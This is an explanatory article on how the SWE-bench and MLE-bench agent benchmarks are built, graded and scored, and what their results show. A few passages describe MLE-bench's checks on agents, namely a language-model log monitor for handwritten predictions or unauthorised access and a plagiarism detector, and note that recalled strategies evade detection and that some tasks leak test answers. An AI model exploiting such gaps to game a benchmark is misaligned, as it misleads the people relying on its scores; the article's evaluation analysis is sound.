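# MLE-bench and SWE-bench: what benchmarks of machine learning competitions and software repair show about AI agents

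## The two benchmarks and the terms needed to read them

SWE-bench and MLE-bench are benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI systems that work on a computer by themselves. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023. Each task is a real bug report or feature request from an open-source software project, and a system succeeds when its code change passes tests that were hidden from it. OpenAI released MLE-bench a year later. Its tasks are past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset, and a system succeeds when its predictions would have earned a medal.

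Both benchmarks were hard at first. In 2023, the best system solved about 2% of SWE-bench tasks, and in 2024, the best system won medals in about 17% of MLE-bench competitions. By autumn 2026, the best systems solved 99% of tasks in a successor to SWE-bench and won medals in 70 to 80% of MLE-bench competitions.

### Benchmarks, agents and scaffolds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Every system gets the same tasks and the same rule, so people can compare new systems with each other and with older ones. The comparison tells people little if the systems can look up the answers, so the makers of a benchmark keep part of it back. In machine learning, that part is the held-out test set, which is data whose correct answers the graders keep from the system and use only for grading. For example, a program trained to tell cats from dogs may have memorised its training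 photographs, so graders test it on photographs that were not in the training data. MLE-bench uses held-out test sets, while SWE-bench holds back test programs instead of data for the same reason.

Until a few years ago, most benchmarks for language models (the programs behind chatbots, which produce text in response to text) graded single answers. The standard one for code was HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems. The model wrote a short function, and the grader ran it against unit tests, which are small programs that call a piece of code and check the result. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued for a new kind of benchmark because models were already scoring near the top of existing ones, and because problems like HumanEval's are mostly self-contained and take a few lines to solve, unlike most of programmers' daily work. They argued that a good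 benchmark has to be difficult for current models but have answers that are easy to check.

Repairing real software fits that description. The average project in SWE-bench has about 438,000 lines of code in some 3,000 files. The average problem report is 195 words long, and the human programmer's fix added or removed about 33 lines. Much of the difficulty is finding where to make the change. A person would search the code, run it, read the error message, try a change and run it again. A test that grades one immediate answer doesn't allow any of these steps.

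An agent is a language model that acts in steps. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, continuing until it submits an answer. The model by itself only produces text, so a program called the scaffold, or harness, prompts it, carries out its commands, feeds back the results and determines what happens next.

The first SWE-bench scores came from models that wrote each fix in a single response, not from agents. Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick files that looked relevant and put them in the prompt. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. Finding the right files was only part of the difficulty, since Claude 2 still solved only 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human fix had changed.

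The same model can score very differently depending on its scaffold. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o in three scaffolds, and it won medals in 0.8%, 4.4% and 8.7% of attempts. The results differed partly because the agent often stopped early in the two weaker scaffolds, sometimes within minutes, although it had 24 hours. The strongest scaffold, AIDE, kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out or it had produced 500 candidate solutions.

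The choice of scaffold seems to matter less with recent models, at least on software repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three scaffolds each. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by less than two percentage points for two of the models, and by 7.5 for the weakest. The small gaps may be partly because systems that solve 96% of the tasks have little room to differ. A score on these benchmarks still reflects both the model and the scaffold. The SWE-bench team now publishes a default ranking in which every model runs in the same small scaffold, which makes the models easier to compare.

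### What the benchmarks contain

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or a requested feature, in one of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the issue was resolved, and must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The project's maintainers had already resolved the issue by reviewing and merging a pull request, which is a proposed code change. To grade the agent's patch, the benchmark runs the tests that came with this pull request, along with older tests from the same project. The main score is the resolve rate, the share of the 2,294 tasks on which all the hidden tests pass.

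Each MLE-bench task consists of a Kaggle competition's description, its data, a grading program, and the final leaderboard of human competitors. The 75 competitions range from classifying photographs to finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls, and the original contests paid out about $1.9 million in prizes. An agent normally has 24 hours and one graphics processor to prepare the data, train models and submit predictions for the held-out test set. The grader then determines where the submission would have placed among the human entries. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% of a large competition, with looser cutoffs in small ones. The main score is the medal rate, which is the share of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal.

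Both benchmarks exist in several versions, and a score means little without the version's name. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team had 93 software developers screen the tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and kept 500. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses larger tasks, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of its 731 public tasks to make SWE-Bench Pro V2. MLE-bench Lite consists of the easiest MLE-bench competitions, those for which an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding the time taken to train models.

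| Version | Released | Tasks | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | Princeton University and University of Chicago |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | OpenAI with the SWE-bench team |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 1,865, of which 731 public | Scale AI |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | 642, with a "Hard" subset of 51 | Scale AI and Reflection AI |
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | 75 | OpenAI |
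| MLE-bench Lite | October 2024 | 22 of the 75 | OpenAI |

### How fast the scores rose

Scores on software repair rose from 2% to 99% across several versions of the benchmark, and some of that rise comes from changes to the tests. In 2024, GPT-4o in the same scaffold, the best open-source one, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had removed many tasks that a competent programmer could not have passed either, and the remaining set also leaned towards quick fixes. Scores also rose steeply within a single version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated, and the company abandoned it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On the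 repaired V2 tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, solves 99.4%.

The best score when MLE-bench was first reported came from OpenAI's model o1-preview in AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. The firmest recent figure is from *ScienceFlow* (2026), whose agent averaged 70.2% over three full runs of 24 hours. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48, with one run for each time limit. It presents 76.0% as the highest rate on the complete benchmark, but *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) had reported 80.0% three months earlier. *Praxist* also reports a baseline of 73.3% for Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. Each of the 75 competitions is worth 1.3 percentage points, so the lead over this baseline is five competitions in a single run. Such margins are too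 small to rank these systems reliably, but agents have clearly improved, from winning medals in about one competition in six to at least two in three within two years.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. SWE-Bench Pro V2 was already saturated when it was released. Claude Opus 5 fails four of the 642 tasks, the runner-up scores 99.1%, and their statistical margins overlap almost entirely. Dan and colleagues say that small differences among the strongest systems are not differences in capability. The benchmark still separates lower-scoring systems, especially on its 51 hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are two points apart on the full set (96.9% and 94.9%) but 31 points apart on the hard tasks (90.2% and 58.8%). MLE-bench is not yet saturated, but nobody knows how far it is from that point, because the maximum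 score requires a medal in all 75 of its Kaggle competitions. When Chan and colleagues checked, only nine people had ever won medals in that many competitions.

Benchmark designers often respond to saturation by making tasks longer. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 software tasks, and an average attempt at one uses 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The best agents solve fewer than 30% of the tasks. But longer tasks are not necessarily more open-ended. The people who wrote these tasks still decided in advance what would count as success, as in all of these benchmarks, whereas much research begins without that decision.

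### Fixed-target tasks and open-ended research

In a fixed-target task, the agent starts with a problem, data and a measure of success that someone else has set, whereas open-ended research includes choosing the question, the experiments and the measure of success.

Take the instruction "improve the AUC on this dataset". AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model sorts cases into two groups. If the task is to spot tumours in scans, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen scan with a tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without one. A coin-flipper gets 0.5 and a perfect model 1. An agent with this instruction may have to be ingenious, but it never has to wonder what it is after. It can set aside part of the training data, try a hundred models on it and keep the best. Chen and colleagues write down this way of working,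 which most current agents follow, as a search for

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} h(m),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all programs the agent could write and $h$ is the score a program gets on data set aside for checking. The agent looks for the program $m^*$ with the highest score. Someone else has supplied $h$.

The instruction "find out why this training run became unstable, and whether it matters" comes with no $h$, so no hidden test will fail if the agent settles on a plausible but wrong explanation. A training run is the long computation in which a model adjusts to its data, and engineers call it unstable when the error, which should fall steadily, suddenly jumps. The cause could be a bad batch of data, a setting that makes the model change too fast, a rounding problem or a faulty chip. The agent has to decide which of these to test first, whether a small rerun would reveal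 anything about the large run, and how many reruns are enough to rule out chance. Judging whether the instability matters is harder, because the answer depends on what people want the finished model for, and perhaps on abilities that nobody has measured yet.

SWE-bench and MLE-bench both consist of fixed-target tasks, but those in MLE-bench are less tidy. Chen and colleagues point out that machine learning work involves expensive, partly random training, whereas unit tests can verify ordinary software. An MLE-bench agent chooses its own experiments and has to interpret noisy results, so its work is somewhat closer to research than repairing a bug is. Research also includes fixed-target work. Once researchers have settled on a question and a way to measure progress, much of what remains is work of this kind, and an agent that excels at it should be of real use to them. People disagree about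 how much of research is fixed-target work and whether skill at it carries over to the rest.

A model that could do AI research unaided might speed up the development of its own successors, and AI companies want to know before that happens. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench Verified as one of its measures of model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it tracks dangerous capabilities. Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench for use under the same framework and the corresponding policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Claude Opus 5 leads SWE-Bench Pro V2 with 99.4%, yet Anthropic concludes in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that it "is not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. Both can be true, which raises the question of what a high score on tasks with a fixed target shows about an agent's ability to do research without one.

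## How SWE-bench turns a software issue into a graded task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. When a programmer fixes a reported bug, the project usually keeps the report, the old code, the fix, and often a test showing that the fix works. These make up a benchmark task, and a mostly automatic process can collect them. Jimenez and colleagues therefore didn't have to write problems or decide case by case what counted as solving them.

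### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started from the most downloaded Python packages, because popular projects tend to be better maintained and more thoroughly tested. They chose 12 projects, including the web framework Django, the algebra system SymPy and the machine learning library scikit-learn, and collected all 93,139 pull requests from those projects.

SWE-bench then kept a pull request only if the project had merged it, it resolved a reported issue, and it changed the project's tests. A program checked all three conditions. It searched for phrases such as "fixes #24", which programmers use to link a change to an issue, and for changed files with "test" in their path. This left 11,407 candidates. The program used each candidate's changes to test files as the hidden tests and all its other changes as the reference patch, the human solution.

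The last filter required running the code. For each candidate, the researchers installed the project as it was before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the reference patch and ran the tests again. At least one test had to go from failing to passing, which is evidence that the tests detect the problem and that the patch fixes it. The tests that changed in this way became the task's fail-to-pass tests. Those that passed both times became its pass-to-pass tests, which check that a patch doesn't break code that already worked.

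The researchers dropped many candidates because the project wouldn't install or run. They also removed tasks whose tests called a function that the reference patch had introduced, since a solver couldn't know what to name it. OpenAI later found that this filter missed some. The final set has 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only one test checks whether a patch resolves the issue.

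### What the agent sees and how the grader decides

The agent gets the issue, the old code, and the comments people posted under the issue before work on the fix began. It doesn't see the reference patch or the maintainers' review discussion.

Whoever runs the benchmark chooses the agent's tools, its instructions and which tasks to include. The research group Epoch AI describes its setup in *SWE-bench Verified*. The agent gets a command line and tools for editing files, but no network access. Epoch AI deletes the part of the project's history that came after the issue, because it contains the human fix, and instructs the agent in the prompt not to change the project's tests. It uses 484 of the 500 Verified tasks, since the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 when it tested GPT-5. Two scores on "SWE-bench Verified" may therefore cover slightly different tasks,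 although the effect is usually small.

To grade a patch, the grader takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. For task $i$, let $F_i$ be the set of fail-to-pass tests and $P_i$ the set of pass-to-pass tests. The grade is

$$r_i = \prod_{t \in F_i \cup P_i} \mathbf{1}[\,t \text{ passes on the patched code}\,],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if test $t$ passes and 0 if it fails. A single failure makes the whole product 0. The resolve rate over $N$ tasks is the average grade:

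$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

A test that is missing from the results counts as a failure. If a patch can't be applied to the code, the grader tries to repair its formatting, and the patch scores 0 if that fails. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older feature scores the same as an empty patch. A patch doesn't have to resemble the human one, and it can earn full marks even if it is slow or hard to read and a maintainer would reject it.

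The first models often wrote patches that could not be applied to the code. When Claude 2 scored 1.96% in 2023, only 43% of its patches applied. Jimenez and colleagues found that most of the patches that applied but failed to solve the task did not pass a single fail-to-pass test. Some attempts came closer. In a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, a model that the researchers had trained edited the right function, but its code behaved as if a certain setting were always on, so it failed a hidden test that switched the setting off.

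### One task from issue to grade

The task django-11451 is small enough to follow from beginning to end. In June 2019, Augustin reported in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* (2019) that Django was doing unnecessary work when people logged in.

A Django website can offer several ways to log in, such as a password or a link sent by email. Django calls the code for each method a backend and tries the backends in turn. The standard backend's `authenticate()` function looks up a username in the database and checks the password. If a visitor logs in another way, this function may receive no username or password, and both variables then hold `None`, which Python uses to represent a missing value.

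Even without a username, the old code searched the database for a matching user, although no such user can exist. When the search found nobody, the code ran the password hasher, a deliberately slow computation that scrambles a password. This delay was unnecessary without a username. Its purpose is to make failed logins take about as long for usernames that don't exist as for those that do, which makes it harder for an attacker to find out who has an account.

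Augustin suggested leaving the function early in this case. Two days later the project merged pull request 11451, whose reference patch adds two lines:

```python
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
# The reference patch adds the next two lines:
if username is None or password is None:
    return
# The database search comes after this point.
```

The lines above the patch also matter because some websites identify people by email address instead of username. On those sites, the address arrives under the name `email`, so `username` is `None` until the code fetches the address and stores it in `username`.

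Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of one of Django's test files, includes a test for the new behaviour. The test calls `authenticate()` with no credentials, then with only a username, then with only a password. It passes only if none of these calls queries the database or runs the password hasher. The old code queries the database in all three cases, so the test fails before the fix and passes after it, as a fail-to-pass test must.

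Suppose an agent relies on the issue's title, which mentions only the username, and writes a patch that checks only for a missing username. When the test supplies a username without a password, the code still queries the database, so the test fails and the agent fails the task.

A different agent might check both values but put the two lines at the top of the function, before the code has fetched the email address. This patch passes the new test, but it rejects anyone who logs in with an email address, because `username` is still `None` when the check runs. Another test in the same file creates a user, logs in with an email address and checks that the same user is returned. This is a pass-to-pass test because it passes on the old code, but it fails on this patch. The grade is therefore 0, even though the patch does everything the issue asked for. GPT-5.2 made the same mistake when OpenAI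 had it recall the fix from memory.

This task is easier than many because Augustin had already written the two lines in his report. Some researchers call such hints "solution leaks". Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, disagree because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix, and many projects ask them to. This is a good defence of the benchmark's realism, but solving such a task is weaker evidence that an agent could have worked out the fix by itself.

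### How developers screened the tasks for SWE-bench Verified

The automatic filters ensure that the human solution passes the tests, but not that someone who has read only the issue could pass them. Some tests require the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentions.

To find such tasks, OpenAI had its 93 developers review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original set. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. They also estimated how long the fix would take. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale, or reported another serious problem.

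This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers had flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with many flagged for both. From the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take more than an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500.

A concern from one of three reviewers was enough to remove a task, so the screening probably removed many sound tasks, as OpenAI acknowledges. A later audit found that it also let some faulty tests through. The remaining tasks are unusually clear. Brand and Denain point out that working engineers often get vaguer requests and have to judge for themselves what the person wants.

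### What the tasks demand

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are quick for someone who knows the project. The table below shows the reviewers' time estimates, the average size of the human fix (from Brand and Denain), and scores from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking. The company runs many models in the same simple scaffold.

| Estimated time for an engineer | Tasks | Average lines changed | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 5 |
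|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 5 | 84% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 14 | 65% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 | 26% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not given | 33% | 100% |

About nine in ten tasks should take less than an hour, though the estimates may be optimistic. Brand and Denain describe a check by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which engineers did six of the tasks. Four of these had estimates of under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the projects. The order of the estimates is still sensible, since tasks with longer estimates needed bigger patches and GPT-5 solved far fewer of them.

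The best systems now solve short and long tasks at nearly the same rate. Claude Opus 5 solves 97% of all tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in second place, solves all 45 tasks expected to take more than an hour. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated.

The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain cite an analysis by Amazon that classed 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. This is partly because the benchmark collects merged pull requests that link to an issue and come with their own tests, which are likely to be small, isolated repairs. According to Deng and colleagues, 161 of the 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines.

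Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and five of the 12 projects supply more than 80%. An agent that is good at Django therefore has a large advantage. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so models have probably seen much of this code in training. A high score is good evidence that an agent can make short, clearly described repairs in well-known Python projects. It is weaker evidence that the agent can work on a company's private code, and hardly any evidence that it can design a new feature.

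### How SWE-Bench Pro differs

Deng and colleagues designed SWE-Bench Pro to fix several of these problems. They left out changes of ten lines or fewer and chose changes that spanned several files. The 731 public tasks come from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. No project supplies much more than 100 tasks, so none dominates the score as Django does in SWE-bench Verified.

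Another 1,134 tasks are private. Of these, 858 come from 12 other open-source projects, and the researchers are holding them back to check later whether agents have become too specialised in the public tasks. The other 276 come from 18 private codebases that Scale AI bought from start-ups. In the first tests, the best model solved 43.6% of the public tasks, but no model solved more than 17.8% of those from start-ups. The two sets of results don't cover the same models, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much harder private code is.

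The researchers took the open-source tasks only from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions of the software to share them on the same terms. They hoped this would discourage AI companies from training on the code. However, OpenAI has found signs that models had seen some of the tasks, though fewer than for SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-Bench Pro also gives the agent more written guidance. Deng and colleagues found their tasks by comparing successive saved versions of a project's code, and many of the changes between versions had no clear matching issue. People therefore wrote a description of each problem from the available records. They added a list of requirements and, where necessary, an interface with the names of the functions and classes that the tests call.

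One task comes from Open Library, a project that aims to create a web page for every published book. The agent has to add Google Books as a source of information on books that Amazon has no record of. The requirements name the function that must do this and specify that if Google Books returns more than one match, the code should log a warning and skip the book, to avoid importing unreliable data. An engineer on the project might have had to discover the problem of multiple matches and decide how to handle it, but the agent is given both the problem and the solution in the requirements.

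The extra guidance makes a large difference. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with it and 8.4% without it, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. These runs had tight limits on steps and cost. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to narrow tests, which reject a good solution if, say, it gives a function a different name. That is surely part of the reason, but the requirements also include decisions the agent would otherwise have to make itself, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

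SWE-Bench Pro tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified but, if anything, they specify the required result more precisely. Deng and colleagues say they are testing whether a model can carry out a repair when given significant detail, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. Dan and colleagues went further for SWE-Bench Pro V2. Their instructions must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but must not reveal how the patch achieves it. Whenever they changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had never seen the task had to solve it from the new text alone.

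### Benchmarks that keep adding tasks

All of these versions are fixed collections, while new models train on newer data. Dan and colleagues note that SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench instead keep collecting new issues, so that a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. Jimenez and colleagues had already pointed out that their process could keep producing tasks with little human work. But the automatic part of that process also let through the unclear issues and unfair tests that OpenAI's reviewers later flagged. Selecting the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 individual reviews, and it would be hard to review each task as carefully in a benchmark that keeps adding new ones.

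## How MLE-bench turns a Kaggle competition into a graded task

SWE-bench grades a patch with tests that the software project had already written, but MLE-bench often can't use a competition's original test set because Kaggle keeps the answers secret even after the contest ends. Chan and colleagues therefore made new test sets, mostly from the training data that Kaggle publishes. They award medals by comparing an agent's score on the new test set with the scores that people earned on the original, so an agent's medal is equivalent to a person's only if that comparison is fair.

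### From 5,673 competitions to 75

The researchers started from 5,673 completed competitions and dropped the community competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly. This left 586, which they screened by hand. At least two engineers from leading AI companies checked each of the final 75.

Each competition had to require machine learning skills that are still relevant, and its description had to be clear enough to work from without the discussion forum. The training and test data had to come from the same distribution, differing only by chance, so that part of the training data could stand in for the test data. The researchers also avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, because models are especially likely to have seen them.

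MLE-bench groups its 75 competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution. The 22 low-complexity competitions, which make up MLE-bench Lite, would each take under two hours, the 38 medium-complexity ones two to ten hours, and the 15 high-complexity ones more than ten hours. Telling dogs from cats in photographs is in the low group, and finding ink in ancient scrolls is in the high group. Seven more competitions form a development set, so that people can tune an agent without practising on the 75.

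### New test data and a local grader

By default, a tenth of the original training data becomes the new test set and the agent trains on the rest. The researchers made exceptions where this was a poor fit. In a contest to predict New York taxi fares, a tenth of the training data would have been over five million rides, while the original test set had 9,914, so they kept the original size. In a contest to predict what H&M's customers will buy next, the new test set is the last seven days of purchases. In one on lung disease, they split the data by patient, so that no patient appears in both sets. For a few competitions, the original test answers were public, so the researchers didn't need a new split.

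MLE-bench checked a new test set by grading the competition's example submission on both the old set and the new one and looking for similar scores. This can reveal a gross error, but it is a weak test of whether the two sets are equally hard for a good model. Some new sets are also very small. The scroll competition came with three training samples, so the agent trains on two and is graded on the third.

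The agent saves its predictions as a table in a standard file format, and a local program scores them with the competition's own metric. The agent can use a separate checker as often as it wants to confirm that the file's format is valid, but the checker never gives a score. People on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time, whereas an MLE-bench agent has to estimate its performance with a validation score, calculated on part of its training data.

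The standard machine for a 24-hour attempt has 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor. A single pass through all 75 competitions takes 1,800 hours of graphics processor time, and o1-preview used about 142 million tokens per pass. These computing demands are one reason many researchers use a subset. One subset, *MLE-bench Lite*, cuts the data from 3.3 terabytes to 158 gigabytes. *AIRA_2* (2026) uses 30 competitions that OpenAI had chosen for testing GPT-5, including 25 of medium or high complexity.

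MLE-bench only recommends its standard hardware and time limit. Several agents in the comparison table of *Pro² Agent* had only 12 hours, but ran on A100, A800 or V100 processors instead of an A10. Two medal rates on the same 75 competitions may therefore come from quite different amounts of computing.

### The rules and how the checks enforce them

An agent must train a model to make its predictions. It may not label the test data by hand, fill in answers it remembers, or look up other people's solutions, many of which are public on Kaggle and GitHub.

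To find violations, a language model reads the agent's logs and code and checks whether the agent wrote its predictions without a trained model, called another language model for help, or tried to get data or code through unauthorised means. Chan and colleagues ran this check on all medal-winning submissions in their first experiments. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's submissions for handwritten predictions and 11.8% of the submissions by Meta's Llama 3.1 for unauthorised access. People then reviewed the flagged runs and found that all of them were false alarms. The check can help reviewers choose which runs to examine, but it isn't reliable enough to disqualify a submission without human review.

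A second tool, Dolos, checks for plagiarism. It compares the agent's code with 50 leading notebooks, programs that Kaggle users published for the same competition. Dolos ignores the names of variables and functions, breaks the code into short sequences and measures how many of them two files share. Similarity above 60% leads to disqualification and a human review. No medal-winning submission in the first experiments exceeded 60%.

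Dolos detects only copied code, so if an agent has learned from its training data which approach won a competition and writes its own version, that version will probably pass. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such reuse of high-level strategies is hard to detect.

### What a medal requires

Kaggle shows competitors a public leaderboard during a contest and ranks them at the end on a private one, which uses different test data. MLE-bench uses the private leaderboard, because some people tune their entries to the public scores. An agent wins a medal if its score would have reached the necessary rank:

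| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Best 40% | Best 20% | Best 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Best 40% | Best 20% | 10th place |
| 250 to 999 | 100th place | 50th place | 10th place, plus 0.2% of the number of teams |
| 1,000 or more | Best 10% | Best 5% | 10th place, plus 0.2% of the number of teams |

MLE-bench applies these cutoffs to every competition, including some for which Kaggle awarded no medals.

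In the Tabular Playground contest of May 2022, 1,152 teams tried to sort the rows of a table into two groups and were scored by AUC. Gold goes to the top 10 places plus 0.2% of the number of teams, which here is 2.3 and rounds down to 2, so a gold medal requires 12th place or better. Silver requires about 57th or better, and bronze about 115th.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the gold threshold as an AUC of 0.99823. To reach it, a model must put fewer than two in a thousand pairs of rows, one from each group, in the wrong order. One of the paper's agents got stuck at 0.98696, or 13 wrong pairs in a thousand, then switched to a neural network and reached 0.99489, or five wrong pairs. It still missed gold, even though it had seen its test score after every attempt, which the standard rules don't allow.

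MLE-bench's maintainers describe this leaderboard as crowded, with very little difference between the top score and the median. An agent can therefore be almost as accurate as the winners and still finish in the middle of the field. To win a medal here, an agent has to eliminate the last few errors in a thousand, which takes skill but might make no difference to anyone using the model.

Aerial Cactus Identification is a more extreme case, in which bronze, silver and gold all require a score of 1.0000 and the median is 0.9991, according to *MLZero* (2025). A perfect submission therefore wins gold, and one that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 150 of the 1,221 teams have a perfect score.

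Medals can be much easier to win in a small competition. A contest to detect insults in online comments has only 50 teams on its leaderboard, so fifth place is enough for gold and 20th for bronze. Ko and colleagues tested agents built on a model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and 17 of the agents' 18 submissions to this contest won gold.

### The first results

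Chan and colleagues published these results in October 2024 and used the AIDE scaffold for all of them. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which estimate how much an average would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment.

| Model | Runs per competition | Valid submission | Above human median | Gold | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 16 | 82.8% ± 1.1 | 29.4% ± 1.3 | 9.4% ± 0.8 | 16.9% ± 1.1 |
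| GPT-4o | 36 | 54.9% ± 1.0 | 14.4% ± 0.7 | 5.0% ± 0.4 | 8.7% ± 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 51.1% ± 3.3 | 12.9% ± 2.2 | 4.4% ± 1.4 | 7.6% ± 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 27.3% ± 2.6 | 6.7% ± 1.4 | 1.7% ± 0.7 | 3.0% ± 1.0 |

o1-preview's lead is many times larger than the standard errors, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are too close to rank. Much of o1-preview's lead came from submitting valid files more often. Among valid submissions, about 20% of o1-preview's and 16% of GPT-4o's won medals, a much smaller gap than the one between their rates across all attempts, 16.9% and 8.7%. The agents often did not use the format checker, although their instructions encouraged it.

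o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts at low-complexity competitions, 8.8% at medium and 10.0% at high. The last two are about equal, perhaps because the labels estimate the time needed for a sensible solution, and a sensible solution may be far from a medal.

More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold, which seems odd for an agent that usually finished below the median. Crowded leaderboards may partly explain this, because a submission good enough for bronze on one is often good enough for gold. Gold made up a third of the medals Pro² Agent later won in its 48-hour run, which were 22 bronze, 16 silver and 19 gold.

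### How far the comparison with humans holds

Kaggle's highest rank, Grandmaster, requires five gold medals, and o1-preview averaged seven on MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues mention this with several caveats, and said in a later talk that comparisons with the human baselines are "not apples-to-apples". The agents and the human competitors took different tests under different conditions.

In most of the competitions, the test data differ from Kaggle's. Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025), in *KompeteAI*, argue that the evaluation is biased because it scores agents on part of the old training data but ranks them on Kaggle's private leaderboard. They built a smaller benchmark from recent competitions, partly for this reason. Chan and colleagues had already reported that example submissions and gold-level ones get results consistent with the human leaderboard, and they expect scores to be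 comparable "especially on average". That is plausible for the average over 75 competitions, but single medals can easily depend on chance. In a contest to identify birds by their song, the new test set has 64 recordings and the bronze threshold (0.874) is barely above the human median (0.866), so a few easy or difficult recordings could decide the medal.

The maintainers have also found several competitions that they prepared wrongly:

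- **TensorFlow Speech Recognition:** the test set contains far more kinds of labels than it should. The same speakers also appear in the training and test data, so a model can do well by learning particular voices.
- **CHAMPS Scalar Coupling**, on forces between atoms: a table of molecular structures leaves out the test molecules.
- **RANZCR CLiP**, on the position of tubes in chest X-rays: the example submission lacks some of the required columns.

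In four other competitions, the agent can recover all or nearly all of the test answers from the files it is given. The maintainers have postponed the corrections to a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating scores already on the leaderboard. Together, these seven competitions account for about nine percentage points of the medal rate.

Agents can also use software and pretrained models that didn't exist during the older competitions, some of which date from 2013. The first agents won medals in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled with later ones. Newer tools would explain this pattern, but so would a difference in difficulty, and Chan and colleagues say many of the later competitions are harder.

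The human scores also have flaws. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes leaks that people found during live Kaggle contests. In SETI Breakthrough Listen, a search for alien radio signals that is now an MLE-bench task, the organisers had processed the data in order of the correct answers. If such a leak isn't fixed before a contest ends, the top human scores partly measure who noticed it. This probably happened in Random Acts of Pizza, where people predict which requests for a free pizza will succeed. One column of the data gives away the outcome, and the required AUC jumps from 0.765 for silver to 0.979 for gold.

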